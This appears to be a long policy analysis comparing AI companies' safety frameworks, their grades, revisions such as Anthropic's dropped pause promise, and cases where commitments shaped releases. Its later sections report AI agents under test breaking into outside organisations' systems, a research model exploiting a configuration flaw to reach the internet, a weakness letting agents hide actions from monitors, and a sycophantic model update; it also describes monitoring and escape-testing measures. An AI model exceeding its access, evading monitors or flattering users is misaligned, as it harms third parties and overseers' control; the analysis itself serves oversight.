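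A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Two researchers split the first round of grading, and two others reviewed all the scores. The researchers published their reasons for every score, more than 100,000 words in total, so a company can find the specific reasoning it disputes.

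| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
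| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The ranking is less informative than the general level of the scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, entirely because of governance and safeguards. Google and Meta have the same total on the first three groups, so Meta's one-point lead over Google comes from governance.

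SaferAI used its usual weights to calculate a "peer ceiling", the grade a company would get if it matched the highest score that any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. This ceiling is 54%, three times the median, so a typical company could triple its grade by adopting promises that its competitors have already made.

This weakens, but does not refute, the excuse that better frameworks are not feasible. Several of the best governance scores belong to G42 and Naver, whose models are further from the frontier than Google's or OpenAI's. An annual audit or a strict board is less of a burden on a company whose models rarely come near a dangerous threshold. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

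### Discretion and missing limits

SaferAI scored wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will", because tentative wording gives outsiders little idea of what a company will do. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for its first level of dangerous capability without committing to them. Google writes in its current framework that it "may also consider disclosing information" to organisations outside government.

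The graders looked for a promise to stop development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest thresholds but did not say what it would do about a model already in use. Meta's promise applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, the promise would no longer apply once a second company had a model that could do the same.

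None of the twelve companies gave a complete risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. It would state both how severe an outcome is and how likely it may be, for instance no more than a one in a million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Some companies specified a severity but no probability. xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google referred to "severe harm" without defining it and scored 10%.

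Without a risk tolerance, it is hard to know how much remaining risk is "acceptable." Two reviewers could follow the same framework, agree on every fact about a model, and still reach opposite decisions. The companies also avoided measurable standards for their safeguards. No company scored above 10% for a standard such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

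### Who can overrule the people in charge?

SaferAI gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for having someone with the standing to challenge that decision, and eight had no equivalent of the chief risk officer found at most banks.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. It scored 90%, the highest of any advisory committee in the assessment, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions afterwards. Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions. SaferAI could not tell whether the officer is supposed to make these decisions or check those of others, and an officer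 who did both would be checking their own work.

Internal audit was even rarer. Internal auditors work for the company but outside the teams they review, and check whether those teams' procedures work. Seven frameworks had nothing on this. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because the company's general internal audit system covers its framework. More companies mentioned outside reviewers. G42 promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's dangers without judging whether the report was right.

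All twelve scored zero on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. This is probably the easiest item on the list to adopt, since a company that wanted outsiders to trust its test results could add it in a sentence.

### What the grades can and cannot tell

SaferAI graded the companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Google published a long report on Argon that its framework did not require. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that includes other evidence, gives Google 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google.

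A company could also earn a good score for a clear threshold that was far too high. The grades depend on judgement too, especially in the choice of weights. If governance had counted for a sixth of the grade instead of a quarter, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would have finished slightly ahead of Anthropic.

SaferAI finished its assessment before Anthropic and Google updated their frameworks, in February and April 2026 respectively. Google's tracked levels partly address the complaint that it had only one threshold level for most risks. Its new governance section would probably add little to its score, since it names no person or committee.

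SaferAI grades the frameworks against a standard it calls aspirational, which is perhaps the biggest limitation of the grades. An aircraft maker can estimate how often a part fails from millions of hours of flight, and it has had decades to learn from crashes. Nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with the help of AI. Anthropic's grade of 34% therefore means that its framework is far from what SaferAI would expect in a mature industry, not that the company does a third of what is possible today.

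### The companies' case for discretion

Google defends its flexible wording by arguing that the science of assessing AI risk "is still developing", so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It says it cannot always foresee which safeguards will suit models more powerful than today's, and may therefore choose them when a model reaches the threshold. It also wants safeguards to be in proportion to the danger, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

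Specific commitments can weaken safety, which answers much of the criticism that the frameworks leave safeguards unspecified and omit numbers. If Google had promised in 2024 to use a particular filter, it might now be maintaining an obsolete one to keep its promise. A fixed limit on successful jailbreaks might encourage engineers to do well on the chosen test while attackers moved on to other methods. A wrong rule can also be worse than a vague one if staff stop thinking once they have complied.

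They answer the criticism about risk tolerance only in part. If estimates of the chance of an attack could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a limit of one in a million would be impossible to enforce. But how many deaths a company regards as severe is a question of values that better science will not settle, and OpenAI and xAI have managed to give figures. Uncertainty is also a reason for wider safety margins, so it does not by itself favour leaving the decision to the developer.

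Google also argues that many precautions work only if the whole industry adopts them. This helps explain why it compares its models with those already available. Spending heavily to protect one model's weights does little good if an equally dangerous model is free to download. But the comparison can also keep the industry's standards low. Suppose three companies each sell a model that could help with a biological weapon, and none has good safeguards. Each can truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change little, because the other two would remain. All three models then stay on sale, even if every company would prefer that none did.

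Some laws now refer to these frameworks, so precise promises carry legal risk. This gives companies a legal reason to be vague as well as a scientific one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one explains a vague commitment.

The case for discretion does not explain the gaps in oversight. Google could name the body that approves a release, and settle who has the final say when a safety team and a product team disagree, without any further research. It already publishes the names of the people who chair one of its review councils. Immature science does not justify doing without auditors either, because a company that leaves more to its staff's judgement has a greater need for someone outside the team to examine how they used it.

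## Have companies weakened their safety frameworks?

Most promises in a safety framework concern models that do not exist yet, so a company can withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. In 2025, OpenAI and Google added clauses that let them relax some safeguards if competitors have weaker ones, and Meta's framework had a comparable condition from the start. The revisions also strengthened some promises, mostly those to publish information.

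### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to outgrow the safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

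Anthropic's policy always had an exception. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The new exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the promise was unconditional.

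Some smaller revisions weakened the frameworks and others strengthened them. Anthropic reported on its web page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six because staff had been rushing them. It also dropped a fixed numerical margin between the tested model and the danger level, which Anthropic couldn't yet measure reliably. But it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and internal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

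The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the standard mainly addressed the risk of many people getting help with weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to fit what it could achieve.

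### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By July, it had updated the policy four more times. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 and its updates |
|---|---|---|
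| Pausing | A promise to pause if safeguards fell short, unless competitors' conduct justified an exception | A promise to delay in two scenarios only |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Security against hackers working for states | Required at later thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A case that the risk is acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which a similar case is only an industry recommendation |
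| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public list of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic promises to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a less careful company, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears most.

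Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which for now covers only models that dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that could help a well-funded group make a new biological weapon, but could not speed up research enough, would not trigger either promise. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, narrows the test again by excluding cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. Still, each narrowing postpones the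 point at which the company might have to delay anything.

Anthropic dropped the lower research threshold at a convenient time. On 10 February, it said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report that day on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it was still examining the danger. But it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable when a model crossed the threshold.

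Version 3.0 also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and removed its references to cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that cyberattacks had only been under "active assessment" and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

### What Anthropic added

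The new Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must discuss the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but wants to proceed partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must explain that reasoning. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

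This goes further than a model card, which can list test results without explaining why the company thinks a release is justified. It also helps with dangerous models that a company uses for months before releasing them. But Anthropic only has to seek external review if a model is highly capable and the public report omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. People at Anthropic decide whether the first condition applies, and they or the trust decide on the second. An April update improved this by letting the trust request a review at any time and approve the reviewers.

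A later update weakened another check. In February, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, so that they could object if the public version was misleading. In July, it reduced this to at least 200 employees of its choosing, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and promises to grade its progress publicly. By 2 April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. Launching a project is a modest achievement, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The Roadmap's value will depend on those later goals and on what Anthropic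 does when it misses one.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

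In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time the study finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

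Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He believed that pausing alone would probably be counterproductive, because Anthropic would fall behind and, while the evidence of danger remained unclear, the world would be more likely to dismiss the pause as a false alarm than to follow it. He thought doing so might be right in some future situation, but did not want a rule that required it in all circumstances. He also argued that staff work hardest towards a target that is difficult but achievable. The safeguards against biological misuse had been such a target, but the next level of security seemed too remote to give them much direction.

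Karnofsky also objected that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The pressure is a real problem with any rule that makes a bad test result have serious consequences for the company running the test. Removing those consequences is one solution, but Anthropic could instead have kept the rule and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

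### The replies to Anthropic

The argument against pausing alone depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors and on its presence at the frontier doing more good than harm. Both may be true, but every leading developer can say the same about itself. If a careful company always keeps up with a careless one, it is also hard to see what difference its care makes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing by the summer of 2026, but only if other companies did so too, and none had promised to go first.

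Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a valuable signal. A company that gave up revenue because it thought its own model too dangerous would be hard to ignore, and might push governments to act. A company that called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then defended a release would attract much less attention. The best response is Karnofsky's worry about a false alarm, though a company that has lost money by pausing is at least unlikely to be exaggerating the danger for publicity.

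Critics also complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Some said Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky wanted more specific examples, but accepted that the impression was easy to form and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it did not break its word in the narrowest sense. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

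Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but ended up moderately in favour of it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that leaving the promise in place and using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred that Anthropic openly back away from the promise and report more, rather than leave in place a promise it would not honour.

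That is a fair defence of dropping the pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither would have given a competitor the lead. They also think a company so worried about collective action should be lobbying harder for regulation. Amodei has since asked for mandatory audits and risk assessments, which partly answers this criticism.

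### Revisions at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that kind and no comparable safeguards. The first framework, published in 2023, had no such exception and did not compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues quote the conditions for using the exception: OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to stay more protective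 than other developers.

Google weakened its Frontier Safety Framework and later partly reversed the change. The first version, published in May 2024, had no clause about competitors. The second appeared on 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Google wrote in the second version that following its own safety measures might depend on other developers doing the same, which could have excused it from almost any of them. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause, under which it may reduce the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Google has also extended the framework to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' wishes, and the internal use of models.

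Meta's framework was weaker to begin with. In the first version, from February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so the threshold itself depends on what competitors' models can do. This lets Meta conclude that its model never reached the threshold, whereas OpenAI has to justify an exception after a model reaches its threshold. The institute credits Meta with later adding more detail on how it identifies risks and how attacks might happen.

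### Measuring risk against a competitor

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework compared their own models' risks with those of other companies' models, openly or by implication. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft, for example, considers how much more help a model gives than existing tools, including models anyone can download.

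Williams and colleagues call this a form of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline situation. They don't object to the general idea, since a comparison with a world without AI, or with the models of 2023, shows what AI has added to the danger. They are concerned about using a competitor's current model as the baseline, because that baseline gets worse whenever the competitor does. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce safety measures because another airline had caused more deaths.

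Suppose companies A, B and C each sell a model that could help with a biological weapon. Each receives 100 dangerous requests a year and blocks 99 of them, so three requests succeed in total. C then cuts costs and blocks only 90. B notices, reasons that attackers can use C's model anyway, and also reduces its blocking to 90. A now has two competitors with weaker safeguards, which gives it a better excuse than B had, so it drops to 90 too. If C falls to 80 the next year, A and B can follow it again without breaking their own policies.

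B's reasoning is right if every attacker knows that C has weaker safeguards and can easily switch to it. All 300 requests then go to C and 30 succeed, whatever A and B do. If no attacker switches, C's weaker safeguards raise the number of successes from 3 to 12, B's raise it to 21, and A's raise it to 30. A and B together add 18 successes, although each justified its decision by saying it would make little difference.

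OpenAI's conditions would help in this example. B would have to stay above C, perhaps by blocking 91 requests, and admit the change. If nobody switched, B's cut would also raise the total from 12 to 20, so B should reject the cut if it assessed the effect honestly. But B makes that assessment itself, and the minimum it must exceed still falls whenever C lowers its standard.

Reality probably falls between the two cases. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it difficult to use. They may also gain from combining two models that are good at different things. Other risks fit the argument even less well. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that relaxes its standards exposes a second group of users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes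 is nearly 2%.

A company would also need to know a lot about its competitor's model and safeguards. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had passed its own threshold, even with complete access to the model. An outsider would know less and could easily miss safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Lowering safeguards also creates a legal problem, because a company that once protected people against a risk will struggle to argue later that the risk was unforeseeable.

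Standards could fall without any company making a large cut, because each might accept a small increase in risk that looks harmless on its own, and the increases would add up. Williams and colleagues think a regulator that monitored the total could prevent this. Anthropic's newer clause could also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

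### Weakening a rule without rewriting it

A company can also leave its framework unchanged but interpret it more loosely. Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes several cases. In one, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

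OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to Gallagher, its framework called for such a model to have safeguards that would stop it from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but it weakened the rule in practice, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the dispute.

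Anthropic made a different kind of change by issuing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before a California law began to require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher calls the new document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the main policy focused on its most important measures, not on every legal obligation. That reason is plausible, but having two documents means the law applies to the vaguer one while the detailed one remains voluntary.

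### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and organised the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators.

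| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F |

Small differences between the letter grades mean little. On the usual American scale, Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B- and OpenAI was 0.02 short of the C+ it had received before. The institute's views also affect what it rewards. Companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. The grades for safety frameworks are not fully independent of SaferAI's, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators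 and some of its evidence, though the institute's own experts did the scoring.

Anthropic has the best grade for its framework even though it withdrew the most prominent promise. The experts graded the whole framework rather than how it had changed, and Anthropic had promised more than the others to begin with. Mistral had never published a framework, so it had none to weaken.

The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The charge is correct for Anthropic, which once promised to pause but now says that, outside its two scenarios, it "would strongly consider" doing so. For OpenAI, "weakened" is fair but "voided" is too strong, because the 2025 clause made its safeguards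 conditional on competitors' behaviour but limited how far it could lower them.

The evidence on Google is mixed. Google weakened its framework in February 2025, then reversed part of that change in September. A stronger criticism is that its current framework falls short of its Seoul promise, which covered development as well as release.

The charge that companies have weakened their safety frameworks is least convincing for Meta if it refers to changes between versions. Meta's first framework already included its condition about competitors, so the condition did not replace a stronger rule in an earlier version. It did, however, narrow the promise Meta had made in Seoul nine months earlier, which had no such condition.

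## When has a safety commitment changed a training or release decision?

Companies have loosened several promises in their safety frameworks, but some of the remaining ones have affected decisions. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because its policy required them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each held back or delayed a powerful model, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. The frameworks only partly explain these decisions. Most of the training pauses came after models under test had entered other organisations' systems, a danger the frameworks barely covered.

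### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to a model unless it could show that the model was well short of the relevant threshold. For Opus 4, that threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it but could no longer rule this out, so it released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It added classifiers to screen questions and answers for a narrow range of weapons information, and it tightened security around the model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

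Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and left it at the lower standard. Comparing the two models makes the policy's effect easier to see. Anthropic matched the safeguards to each model's test results, as the policy required. If it had mainly wanted to look careful, it could have announced stronger safeguards for both. No law required the stronger safeguards, and no known incident had prompted them. They also had drawbacks, since classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

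However, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before the release, and there is no sign that the policy delayed Opus 4. The policy changed the safeguards, but the case doesn't show that Anthropic would have held the model back if they had not been ready.

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in software. Its framework can hardly have required this, because it had stopped covering cyberattacks weeks earlier. Anthropic more likely restricted the model because of the software flaws it had already found. The decision reflects well on the company's judgement but badly on its framework, which left out the danger the company acted on.

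Other motives are possible. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of chips loses less by restricting it, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Government pressure is a weaker explanation. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic a month before Mythos Preview came out, so The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* has the order of events wrong when it reports that a dispute with the US government over the rollout of the Mythos models culminated in the blacklisting.

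### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch, and on 2 May it published an account of what had happened.

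OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, so the rule did not affect the decision. OpenAI had also revised its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but that framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons, not sycophancy.

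As with Google's Bard, some of the people who examined the product had doubts, but those in charge released it anyway. The evidence about the motive is better here because OpenAI admitted that it gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' impressions. But this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders could see the model's flattery but not the testers' warnings. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even if it could not measure them precisely, and that promise became relevant again with GPT-6.1 Astra.

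### Harm before release

Most of the commitments described so far take effect when a company releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and found more cases. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The systems that an experimental model reached included an Australian health database, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

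Nobody had released the models in question for this kind of use, so a promise not to release a dangerous model could not have prevented the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves this gap at its "High" capability threshold, where OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The framework does not require safeguards during development until the next threshold, "Critical", which OpenAI had not yet assigned to any model in July.

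OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had in place for customers at the time of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is right, the company had the means to stop its agents but had not applied them where the agents were working. OpenAI admitted a similar gap in its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had focused on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had left some other training and testing with tools unmonitored.

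Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

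OpenAI also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

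The framework probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI's August post gives two reasons for slowing down, the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, ties the two-week pause to the incident. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop regardless of its earlier promises, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and more investigations. By mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in response to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

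The repairs did not prevent another failure. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

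Again, a failure prompted the pause, and OpenAI decided when it was over. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, which cover the models customers use, but the two groups had not verified this. The July incident happened outside those safeguards.

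At the end of August, Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its framework did not cover cyberattacks, so the incidents again explain the decision better than the framework does. A separate six-week delay, which Amodei announced in November, is still in force. It fits neither of the two scenarios in which Anthropic's framework requires a delay.

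A company that stops after an accident seems to be showing responsibility, whatever its framework requires, and the pauses were costly. But a safety framework is supposed to help a company identify a danger before the accident. OpenAI used its framework to do this for one model, Astra, in the summer of 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evaluators concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first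 model at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI announced that it had paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but for its other strong models it required this only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems.

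This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a threshold changed its conduct. The extra monitoring applied only to Astra and began when OpenAI made its finding. It went beyond the general repairs made after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, and it matches the framework's promise to require safeguards during development at the Critical level. However, the incident must have made people at OpenAI more receptive to such measures, and it is hard to know how strictly the company would have interpreted its own rule otherwise.

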